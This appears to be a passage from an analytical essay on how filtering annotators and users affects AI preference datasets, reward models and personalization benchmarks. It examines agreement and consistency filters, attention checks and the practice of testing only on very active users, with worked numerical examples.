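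A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how a reward model handles contested items. Two reward models could both be right on every item where annotators split 90/10, while on the 60/40 items one always scores the majority's choice higher and the other always scores the minority's choice higher. They would get identical scores on the filtered test, but chatbots trained with them would behave differently where people disagree.

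Accuracy can also hide errors about how large a majority is, as it did in the earlier simulation with tweets. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from Community Alignment's), which found that training on combined labels rewards language models for a decisive choice as much when annotators disagree as when they agree.

### How much disagreement is error

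The same 2025 study looked at HelpSteer2 and another preference dataset, MultiPref. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the study attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. Researchers call the rest human label variation, differences that come from an ambiguous task or from people's own judgment. Errors come from things such as a misread instruction, a wrong click or a faulty interface.

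If those proportions hold elsewhere, a rule that dropped every disputed item would lose more than three legitimate differences for each plain mistake. Actual rules are milder. HelpSteer2's final step removed only items whose ratings differed by more than 2 points, and errors may be more common among large gaps than small ones. Wang and colleagues chose 2 points to balance noise against the amount of data kept, and they recognized that annotators can disagree because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings.

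Some disagreement comes from asking annotators to judge two things at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 62% of the time. When the questions were asked separately, agreement was 69% on which response was more helpful and 67% on which was safer. An annotator who values safety and one who values helpfulness can disagree about the overall winner while agreeing on both narrower questions. Removing either annotator would lose good information about both helpfulness and safety.

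### When filtering produces better models

Agreement filters are easiest to justify on tasks with a right answer. Suppose three annotators each solve a problem correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and always lead to the same wrong option. The majority is right about 90% of the time. If the project keeps only items on which all three agree, 98.5% of the remaining labels are right, but almost half the items are discarded. The smaller dataset can still be better, especially when a reward model would otherwise learn from many wrong labels.

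Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested a related filter on Anthropic's 2022 data. Most pairs have only one label, so they couldn't measure human agreement directly. Instead, they trained a reward model on all the training data, computed the gap between its two scores for each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. To check whether the gap could stand in for agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times for more than half, and it matched the original human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, nearly 40% of pairs split 9–3 or more evenly.

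They then trained three language models using the filtered data. The best results came from keeping 40% to 60% of the pairs, depending on the model. GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to the dataset's chosen responses 70% to 90% of the time, which was 6 to 9 percentage points higher than the best result from randomly selected pairs. Filtering out too many pairs usually made the results worse, and Lin and colleagues think the reward model learned an oversimplified preference in those cases.

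However, the filtered reward models were barely more accurate on the test set. Their "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy predicted from a model's own score gaps, rose while their actual accuracy hardly changed, which means they had become more confident. That may make reinforcement learning work better, but the evidence for better chatbots comes from one LLM judge, so we can't tell whether people who disagreed with the original labels liked the new answers.

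HelpSteer2's results are encouraging but don't show how much the filter helped. A reward model trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, while the same base model scored 79.1% with OpenAssistant's data and 73.9% with Anthropic's. HelpSteer2 also had newer responses and used detailed ratings instead of simple choices, which could also explain some of the gap. On a separate part of the test, built from older preference datasets, it had no advantage, scoring 66.5% against 66.7% and 68.8% for the other two, though that part may favor models trained on older data.

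Stiennon and colleagues tried filtering their training data and found that it generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out workers who agreed less often did not help. Combining labels reduced noise more effectively. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% without excluding anyone. But a majority label doesn't record how many labelers disagreed, which matters if the aim is to learn how opinion divides.

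### When a dissenting label is a mistake

Whether to remove a dissenting label depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. Evidence about a fact and evidence about a community's views call for different treatment, so his examples give four cases:

| Question | Annotators' role | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgment | An error, if the label departs from what the designers want |
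| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Someone is wrong, though it may be the majority |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | Part of the answer, because opinion is divided |
| Should the model take a side on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | A vote that counts, even if it loses |

Coyne classifies all three OpenAI projects as extending the designers' judgment. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to test candidates against those preferences. OpenAI also wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which is a reason to seek information the researchers lacked. But a candidate would have lost points for flagging something as offensive to a group the researchers knew little about.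 Coyne calls this kind of conflict between a project's methods "self-defeat".

On questions of fact, agreement among annotators is useful evidence, but the majority can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers noticed that their workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. If two annotators are impressed by a link and a third clicks it and finds it dead, an agreement filter removes the careful one. Checking answers against a reliable source or asking an expert protects against this better than counting votes. Self-contradiction is also a better reason to distrust an annotator than disagreement with others.

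When annotators supply evidence about a community's views, Coyne advises against judging quality by whether annotators agree with each other or with the designers' own answers. The record should keep the percentage of annotators on each side. When annotators have authority, a majority may still decide the outcome, but removing likely dissenters before the vote takes away the reason to respect the result.

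A single judgment of which response is better can mix all of these questions, so Coyne recommends splitting it up and treating each part according to its purpose. A project could then filter ratings of factual accuracy for agreement and leave ratings of tone or political balance unfiltered. HelpSteer2 already collects separate ratings, but its final rule drops items when annotators disagree about overall helpfulness. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the finished data, so many of the disputes it removed may have been about facts. But that correlation covers only the items that were kept, and disputes about taste may have been more common among those removed.

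## Removing inconsistent or inattentive annotators

Consistency filters drop annotators who fail attention checks or contradict their own earlier answers. They compare each person's answers with that person's other answers, not with other people's, so someone with unusual tastes can pass as easily as anyone else by answering consistently. They therefore seem less likely than agreement filters to exclude people for their views. But consistency is hard to measure, and several methods meant to measure it are also affected by annotators' opinions.

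### What the checks measure

An attention check is an item that includes its own correct answer. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people in the US to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer them. They added three prompts as attention checks, each with an instruction to choose a rating within a given range, such as 40 to 60. Eight of the 108 participants failed at least one and were excluded. Someone choosing numbers at random would land in a range that wide about a fifth of the time, so they would have less than a 1% chance of passing all three. Strict rules also exclude some good annotators. A careful person who slips on 2% of such items has about a 6% chance of failing at least one of three.

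These checks catch people who aren't reading. To test whether those who do read have stable views, a project can show them the same item again later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported such a test.

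A consistency check with 20 repeated questions can still misclassify annotators. Suppose annotators choose between two responses and must match their earlier choice at least 70% of the time. An annotator who matches their earlier choice 80% of the time in the long run has a 9% chance of failing, and one who guesses has a 6% chance of passing.

Annotators can rate consistently and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only weakly on similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the first. Two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but not every time.

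Repeated items don't catch annotators who consistently misunderstand the task. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if the designers meant something else. Filtering on repeats can also remove people with real but weak preferences. Suppose half of a project's annotators choose response A 95% of the time, and the other half choose response B 70% of the time. On a repeated item, the first group will match their earlier choice about 90% of the time and the second group 58% of the time. If the filter removes the second group, support for A rises from 62.5% to 95%.

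### Answers without an opinion

The best argument for consistency filters is that some answers express no preference. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give to be cooperative, or to avoid seeming ignorant, when they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain many such answers, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine people's views.

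Their first evidence comes from PRISM, where participants scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of those pairs (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache as both 89 and 15.

Most of the 136 pairs are weaker evidence than these examples. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the responses were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the responses differed and may have deserved different scores. Even among the 65 pairs with identical responses, both responses came from the same model in only 44.

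A robustness check in the appendix has the same problem on a larger scale. It uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% of which differ by at least 15 points. Each opening message in PRISM went to up to four models, and the participant scored every reply. Four replies make six pairs, so 1,396 people with about six conversations each would produce roughly 50,000 pairs. The pairs in the check are therefore probably mostly different models' replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently.

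The 44 exact repeats are the best evidence, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | The reply to "Hello" |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or carelessness | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
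| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases of small talk, such as greetings and thanks, went into the first group. This is largely a result of the method, because the coder asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only repeats with different scores, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. Some of these cases may not involve ratings from separate occasions, because after the opening message PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side, and these were sometimes identical.

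Even so, preference seems unlikely to explain why someone would score the same greeting both 10 and 100. Dropping small talk from data about values would remove many of these inconsistent scores without removing any annotators.

### Consistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across all annotators, inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with average harm rating. If inconsistent answers were random noise around a shared view, the two halves should have had similar averages.

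However, PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so this measure of consistency had to come from different ones. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and a theme counted for an annotator only if she had rated at least five of its prompts. The measure is

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her ratings}}$$

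where the random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A value near 1 means that her ratings within the theme vary as much as her ratings in general. A lower value counts as more consistent.

A careful annotator can easily get a high value because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues created the prompts by having a language model write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful. One of their examples ranges from a question about how a lock works to a request for a quick way to pick a house lock without leaving a trace. They kept at most two versions of each request, but a theme can still include both mild and serious prompts. An annotator who tells these prompts apart will look less consistent than one who rates them all 80.

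The ends of the scale may also distort the measure. Dividing by a person's overall variance deals with people who give nearly every prompt the same score, but not with people who reach the top of the scale only on serious topics. In this invented example, two annotators rank ten prompts in the same order and would give exactly the same scores again. One is 40 points stricter than average and the other 40 points more lenient, within the limits of the scale:

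| Annotator | Five prompts in a serious theme | Five milder prompts | Inconsistency in the serious theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.04 |
| Lenient | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 |

The strict annotator looks far more consistent only because her ratings have reached the top of the scale and can't go higher. In a theme of milder prompts, the lenient annotator would look more consistent, because that annotator's ratings can't go below zero. This effect could explain part of the correlation if most themes contain mainly serious prompts. Comparing only annotators whose average ratings are near the middle of the scale would help test this, and having annotators rate the same prompts twice would be better still.

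Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a more direct test with seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent, and on those, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but 22% and 24% for two pairs on technical subjects. Annotators may have seen a real difference between the requests in one of the technical pairs, about a nuclear reactor, because the average ratings were 15 points apart. A follow-up survey found inconsistent answers from two of its 15 participants (13%).

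### How much the filter changes

The headline 13.2-point gap overstates the effect of removing inconsistent annotators because it compares the more consistent half with the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The finding that filtering flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts needs a similar correction, because it seems to combine the results of two opposite filters. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the inconsistent half differed on 11 (7%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts. Keeping a random half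 of the annotators would probably also flip some close verdicts, and that comparison would show how much of the 11% is due to consistency.

Changing one verdict in nine still matters, especially when the changes tend in one direction. If the lenient annotators were giving their real views, a safety model trained without them would classify more borderline requests as harmful than the full group would.

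Inattention doesn't easily explain the difference, because all 100 annotators had passed the attention checks. Age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures barely predicted inconsistency either. Differences between annotators accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variation, while differences between themes accounted for about half. The same person may be consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another, so removing all of that person's ratings discards good ones along with bad ones.

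A filter unrelated to demographic traits can still change the opinions in a sample. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, but such traits explained only about 2% of the variation, and people with the same background often disagreed. The retained sample could therefore match the original on age, education and politics and still give noticeably higher harm ratings.

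Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. They measured changes in the labels and did not train a model on the filtered data.

### Inferring attention from users' choices

Companies that collect choices from their own users can't easily use repeats or attention checks, because users write their own prompts and have no duty to answer carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should usually choose the stronger model's response, while careless users should choose it about half the time. If attentive users choose it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

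$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

An algorithm uses each user's past choices to estimate her attentiveness on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (fully careful). The company keeps only the users who score highest.

Keeping the top 80% improved DPO in all eight of Cai and Li's main comparisons. When trained on all the data, the model beat its starting version on 51% to 67% of test prompts, depending on the setup. Filtering raised those rates by 1 to 8 percentage points, even though it left less training data.

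All 400 users in these experiments were simulated. A reward model determined the attentive users' choices, and careless users sometimes chose at random instead. Every attentive user therefore had the same taste, so the filter had no minority to remove by mistake. The same reward model also scored the results. In half of the comparisons, exactly 80% of the users were highly attentive, so the cutoff matched their true share. Scores on separate tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly rose slightly too, which is some evidence that the gains weren't limited to the reward model's scores. The experiments show that removing random choices can help, but they didn't test the filter on real people who disagree.

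A simple calculation suggests that filtering by attentiveness could remove careful annotators whose preferences differ from the reward model's. In the main experiments, the reward model preferred the stronger model's response 98% of the time. Suppose a user reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's plainer answers in 40% of cases. She chooses the stronger model's answers 60% of the time, so her attentiveness is (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.98 − 0.50), or about 0.21, which is almost the same as the 0.2 of the careless users in one of the simulations.

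Cai and Li acknowledge this problem, noting that a fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same data as one who always prefers it but pays attention only a fifth of the time. No algorithm can distinguish the two users using only their choices. As one remedy, they suggest grouping users by background or topic and estimating a separate $\mu$ for each group, but this preserves only differences between groups. They also suggest estimating each user's $\mu$ with an existing reward model, but this brings in the tastes of the people who supplied that model's training data.

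This score is meant to measure attention, but it works like an agreement filter in that it compares each user's choices with what other people are expected to choose.

### Separating careless annotators from dissenters

Other methods look for patterns in disagreement. Careless annotators tend to disagree with others at random, while annotators who share a minority view disagree with the majority in the same way. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that uses this distinction. It jointly estimates each annotator's competence and whether groups of annotators consistently give different labels. Where they do, it can infer a separate label for each group instead of counting the smaller group's answers as errors. In tests on synthetic and real data, it recovered the groups' different labels and reduced the influence of spam. This kind of method may give less protection to a person whose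 unusual view no group shares, because it needs several people to show the same pattern.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that each comparison has one true preference. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates how often each annotator matches them, and uses those estimates to improve the guess, repeating until the results settle. Comparisons on which reliable annotators agree count for more during training.

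"Reliability" here means agreement with an inferred consensus, so someone who consistently gives the same minority answer can score poorly. In MultiPref, one of the two datasets used, the lowest-scoring annotators scored poorly because they had labeled very few items. Dropping low scorers would then mostly remove the people who contributed least.

The method also removes more contested items, because training leaves out ties, and the share of MultiPref's comparisons that were ties rose from 12% under simple vote counting to 29% under the new method. Benchmark results mostly improved. With DPO and a Llama model, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on one benchmark and from 43.7% to 46.6% on another. With a Qwen model, the win rate on the second benchmark fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Both benchmarks use an LLM judge, so they show little about whether people with minority tastes were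 better served.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from finding unreliable people. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for an item as one person, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They took differences between these positions as useful signals of annotation quality. But NVIDIA added a fourth and fifth rating only when the first three were far apart, so the later positions may look different because the items were harder to judge. The method mostly improved results on this dataset too, which suggests giving less weight to disputed items may help even when a project can't tell who labeled them.

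### Who fails attention checks, and what passes them

Attention checks can also change who is in a sample. In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that passing these checks in surveys was related to politically relevant characteristics, so excluding people who fail limits how widely the results apply. Direct evidence from preference datasets is scarce, so it is hard to estimate how much attention checks skew these datasets by age, education or ethnicity.

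Limited English is one likely reason annotators fail checks. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports the researcher Litman's finding that apparent bots in survey data are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the payment. Removing people who lie about where they live is reasonable, but a check that depends on reading a long English instruction can also remove honest annotators with weaker English. This adds to the effect of requiring fluency at recruitment.

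AI systems, however, pass these checks easily. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of checks over 6,000 trials. The checks included following instructions, solving logic puzzles and answering questions designed to expose a machine.

This proves that AI can get through, but not that it often does. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up separate risks. A newer study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, concluded that they had not yet done so. Both groups include people who work for or have advised Prolific, which has an interest in the answer. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the newer study "rigorous" but warned that human fraud, sometimes aided by language models,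 is a broader problem.

People can also take part themselves and use AI for only some of their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied participants who did this on open-ended questions in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. Preference projects that ask annotators to explain their choices face the same risk, because an auditor may mistake a chatbot's explanation for the annotator's own thoughtful reasoning.

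Stricter attention checks could increase the share of automated accounts in the retained sample. Suppose 5% of a project's accounts are automated and nearly all of those pass the checks. If 90% of real people also pass, automated accounts make up about 5.5% of the retained sample. If stricter checks let only half of real people pass, that share rises to about 9.5%.

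## Requiring long histories and testing on the most active users

Preference datasets lose annotators at recruitment and at quality checks. Personalization datasets also lose users with short histories, because a model can't adapt to someone it has no data about. A test of personalization needs at least two records from each user, one for the model to learn from and one to score it on. Most designs need more. PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personalized reward models, requires at least five preference pairs per user.

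A low history threshold like that is a technical requirement, but some researchers go further and test only on the users with the longest histories. These users supply more test questions, which makes their scores less noisy, and differences between methods are easier to see when every method has plenty of data. However, selecting for activity inflates the result if active users gain more than others. In the earlier example, favoring users with long histories more than doubled the reported gain.

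### What LaMP and LongLaMP measure

Researchers often test personalized language models on the LaMP benchmark and on LongLaMP, which extends it to longer texts. Both give a model some of a user's past records and ask it to predict something else the user did, such as which tag she gave a film, how many stars she gave a product or what title she wrote for a paper. The user's actual tag, rating or text counts as the right answer. Researchers often score written answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a model imitates a person, which may differ from how much that person would like its responses.

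Both benchmarks set a minimum profile size. *Personalized Graph-Based Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Au, Dimacali and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule excludes the vast majority of users and makes the results less representative of real use. Each benchmark also has an email task, but the emails are private or require a license, so researchers often skip it and test mostly on public writing and ratings.

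A long history helps partly because it is more likely to contain something relevant. Many methods use retrieval, searching the user's records for the few most similar to the current request and adding them to the prompt. If each record independently has a 2% chance of being relevant to a given request, a user with 20 records has at least one relevant record 33% of the time, and a user with 200 records has one 98% of the time.

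Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested retrieval from user histories that lacked relevant records. On the task of writing academic paper titles, retrieving one record from the full history raised ROUGE-1 from 47.6 to 50.5. When they limited each user's history to the 100 records least similar to the request, retrieval scored 47.5, so the gain disappeared even though users still had plenty of records.

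### From OPPU to LINEUP

The same paper introduced OPPU (One PEFT Per User), which trains a separate adapter for each user. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, typically less than 1% of the model's size, that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Tan and colleagues first trained a shared model on each task with other people's data, then trained one adapter per test user on that user's history. The personalization gain is the improvement over the shared model's score without the adapter.

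The OPPU paper tested on the 100 users with the longest histories in each LaMP task and trained the shared model on everyone else. Its stated reason was that users who want to own a personal model need to contribute extensive data. This makes sense for a product aimed at enthusiasts, but the results give little idea of how well OPPU would work for a typical user.

Training time is a reason to test on few users. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that training one OPPU adapter for product rating takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 100 users would take about 33 hours. But picking 100 users at random would also keep the test small, so training time is not a reason to choose the most active ones.

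Later researchers kept the protocol. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, present LINEUP, which replaces separate adapters with shared components and only eight adjustable numbers per user. They followed OPPU's choice of test users on six LaMP tasks and also picked the users with the longest histories for three LongLaMP tasks:

| Task | Test users | Other users | Average records per test user |
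|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP: movie tagging | 100 | 829 | 56 |
| LaMP: news categorization | 49 | 274 | 220 |
| LaMP: product rating | 101 | 19,899 | 960 |
| LaMP: news headlines | 100 | 1,543 | 270 |
| LaMP: academic titles | 101 | 14,581 | 443 |
| LaMP: tweet paraphrasing | 100 | 13,337 | 121 |
| LongLaMP: abstracts | 101 | 22,620 | 1,291 |
| LongLaMP: product reviews | 100 | 15,997 | 561 |
| LongLaMP: topic writing | 100 | 16,136 | 261 |

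In six of the nine tasks, the test users make up less than 1% of the people in the data, and those people had already passed the benchmark's own minimum.

Keeping the protocol made it easy to compare methods. On LaMP, Sui and colleagues tested LINEUP and up to eight alternatives on the same people, and LINEUP had the best average score on all 12 measures. This is good evidence that LINEUP works better than the others for very active users. But they designed it to serve many users, storing 16 bytes for each, compared with 8.4 million for OPPU. Most people on a service that large are unlikely to have hundreds of records.

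Some of the tests are also smaller than the number of users suggests. The product rating test has only 112 ratings to predict. In the original OPPU results, the average error on this test fell from 0.223 stars to 0.179, so the total error across all 112 ratings fell from about 25 stars to 20.

News categorization has many more test questions, but they come from a few people. The 49 test users account for 6,033 questions, while the 274 other users account for 3,662. Choosing the most active users for testing already favors them, and averaging accuracy over questions rather than people gives the most active of them even more weight.

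### How gains vary with activity

Tan and colleagues recognized that many users are less active than those in OPPU's main test, so they ran a second test on movie tagging and tweet paraphrasing, with 20 random users from each of several activity ranges. OPPU beat the baselines at every activity level. When they combined it with retrieval, its lead grew as histories got longer, as one would expect if testing on active users overstates the gain for everyone else.

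PER-PCS, the method introduced in *Personalized Pieces*, showed a different pattern. It builds a new user's adapter from pieces of other people's adapters, so it relies less on the user's own history. Tan and colleagues tested it with 10 users per activity level and found it relatively stronger for users with fewer than 20 records. Both PER-PCS and OPPU beat the non-personalized model at almost every level.

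*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, which trains a second network to read a user's profile and produce an adapter without any training on that user. Profile-to-PEFT performed about as well as OPPU at every history length tested, including very short ones. The main text doesn't give the number of users at each length.

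Samples of 10 or 20 users are too small to show reliably whether a method helps on average. Suppose a method's true average gain is 5 points and individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points. A random sample of 10 users would show no gain, or a loss, about 21% of the time. With 20 users this would happen 13% of the time, and with 100 users less than 1% of the time.

OPPU's results on randomly chosen users provide another check. The PER-PCS tests used 100 random users per task, and the Profile-to-PEFT tests used 200, or a fifth of the users on smaller tasks. Both included OPPU for comparison. This table gives OPPU's gain over a model trained on the task without personal data, in percentage points of accuracy for the first two tasks and ROUGE-1 points for the others:

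| Task | Most active users (original OPPU test) | Random users (PER-PCS test) | Random users (Profile-to-PEFT test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Movie tagging | +12.2 | +12.3 | +0.5 |
| News headlines | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Academic titles | +4.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tweet paraphrasing | +1.2 | +1.3 | −2.9 |

The first column, for the most active users, clearly has the highest numbers only for academic titles, and it has the lowest for news headlines. It would have the highest throughout if testing on them always inflated the gain. The comparison is rough, because the Profile-to-PEFT tests used a different base model and each team trained its shared model on different users. Still, the results give no sign of a large, consistent inflation among people who meet LaMP's minimum, though they can't show what happens below it.

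Active users may also be easier to predict without any personal data. On movie tagging, the non-personalized model was right 47.8% of the time for the most active users in the OPPU test and 34.0% for the random users in the PER-PCS test. Both studies used Llama-2-7B as the base model, but PER-PCS trained its shared model on only a quarter of the users, which may explain some of the gap. Researchers can't credit a high score on active users to personalization unless they measure the baseline on the same users.

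How active users are can affect training as well as testing. PER-PCS sorts potential contributors into 50 clusters and takes adapter pieces from the most active person in each, so heavy users shape the models that everyone else gets. In two tasks, other ways of choosing the 50 contributors made little difference to the average score, though an average could hide losses for particular kinds of people.

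In the Profile-to-PEFT experiments, Tan and colleagues varied both the number and the variety of training users. Increasing the share of users from 20% to 100% barely helped. Drawing them from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10 raised the F1 score on classification tasks from about 51 to 56 for test users who were unlike most of the training population. A history threshold that removes a whole type of user could therefore do more harm than expected from the drop in sample size alone.

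### Shortening an active user's history

Sui and colleagues also tested LINEUP under what they call cold-start conditions. They kept the same very active test users and the same test questions, but gave each method only a user's earliest records, starting with one and doubling up to 32. These are the gains in accuracy on news categorization, in percentage points over a shared model that used no personal data and scored 78.3%:

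| Method | 1 record | 32 records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | −3.3 | +0.5 | +3.4 |
| PerFit | −10.4 | −5.9 | +3.5 |
| OPPU | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| LINEUP | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.9 |

PerFit adjusts the model's internal activations for each user. Both PerFit and retrieval look clearly useful with full histories, but with only one record they make the model worse than using no personal data. Results from a benchmark that includes only users with long histories can therefore be misleading about whether personalization helps new users, as well as by how much.

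On news headlines, the amount of history mattered much less. OPPU beat the shared model by 2.9 ROUGE-1 points with one record and by 3.0 with the full history. An adapter seems unlikely to learn that much about a person's taste from a single article, so much of the gain may come from learning features common to the whole dataset, such as the usual form of a headline.

This kind of test has a real strength. Because the people and the questions stay the same, any change in the score comes from the change in the available history. But a heavy user whose history has been cut to one record is still a heavy user. Let $G_1$ be a method's gain with one record and $G_{\text{all}}$ its gain with a full history. The amount by which a test on active users overstates the gain for cold-start users with one record is

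$$E[G_{\text{all}}\mid\text{active}]-E[G_1\mid\text{cold-start}].$$

Adding and subtracting $E[G_1\mid\text{active}]$ splits this into two parts:

$$\big(E[G_{\text{all}}\mid\text{active}]-E[G_1\mid\text{active}]\big)+\big(E[G_1\mid\text{active}]-E[G_1\mid\text{cold-start}]\big).$$

Shortening histories measures the first part, the effect of having less data. For retrieval on news categorization, this effect is 3.4 − (−3.3), or 6.7 points. Shortening histories does not measure the second part, the effect of being a different kind of person, which could be positive or negative.

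Active users whose histories have been shortened may still differ from people who rarely write reviews. Someone who has reviewed 900 products may have settled habits, so even one review could help predict the next. A person who reviews something only when it breaks may write very differently the next time. Active users may also ask for different things. A professional critic and an occasional reviewer need different help from a writing assistant, but a shortened-history test takes all its questions from users like the critic.

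The age of the records is another problem. Sui and colleagues kept each user's earliest records, which for a very active user could be years older than the test question, while a new user's only record may be from last week. In this respect, the test could make personalization look worse than it would be for real newcomers.

A user's first records can also be unusual. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025) describes research by Fan and colleagues on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from a website. The site encouraged new members to rate popular films until they reached a minimum number, and the first 15 or so ratings revealed little about their tastes. Keeping only the first few records of each history would retain those ratings.

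### Users who have written one review

To learn about people with short histories, researchers have to test on people who really have them. Au and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose from product and hotel reviews. One of its four datasets is in Brazilian Portuguese. Profiles average between 1.05 and 1.14 reviews, compared with hundreds in most of the OPPU and LINEUP tests.

They report that more than 99.99% of users in the Amazon reviews data have fewer than three reviews. Short histories are very common among Amazon reviewers, but that figure probably describes only their own sample of 184,771 users and 198,668 reviews. Winter used two other sets of Amazon ratings, for CDs and toys, and at least a quarter of the users in each still had five or more ratings after she removed low ratings and thinned the data at random.

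Au and colleagues compared their own method, PGraphRAG, with retrieval from the user's own history, which they call LaMP after the benchmark. PGraphRAG also searches reviews that other people wrote about the same product or hotel. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for writing full reviews with GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | No retrieval | User's own history | PGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 16.9 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
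| Hotel reviews | 22.3 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| Product feedback | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Portuguese product reviews | 17.0 | 16.8 | 19.4 |

The user's own history made almost no difference in any of the four tasks. With a Llama model, it helped slightly in two and hurt in the other two, including a 3.2-point drop on hotel reviews. For people with about one past review, history alone improved personalization by roughly zero.

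PGraphRAG raised ROUGE-1 by about 15% over history-only retrieval on long texts and about 5% on short ones. It didn't consistently improve star-rating predictions: it beat history-only retrieval in one of four tasks with Llama and two of four with GPT-4o-mini.

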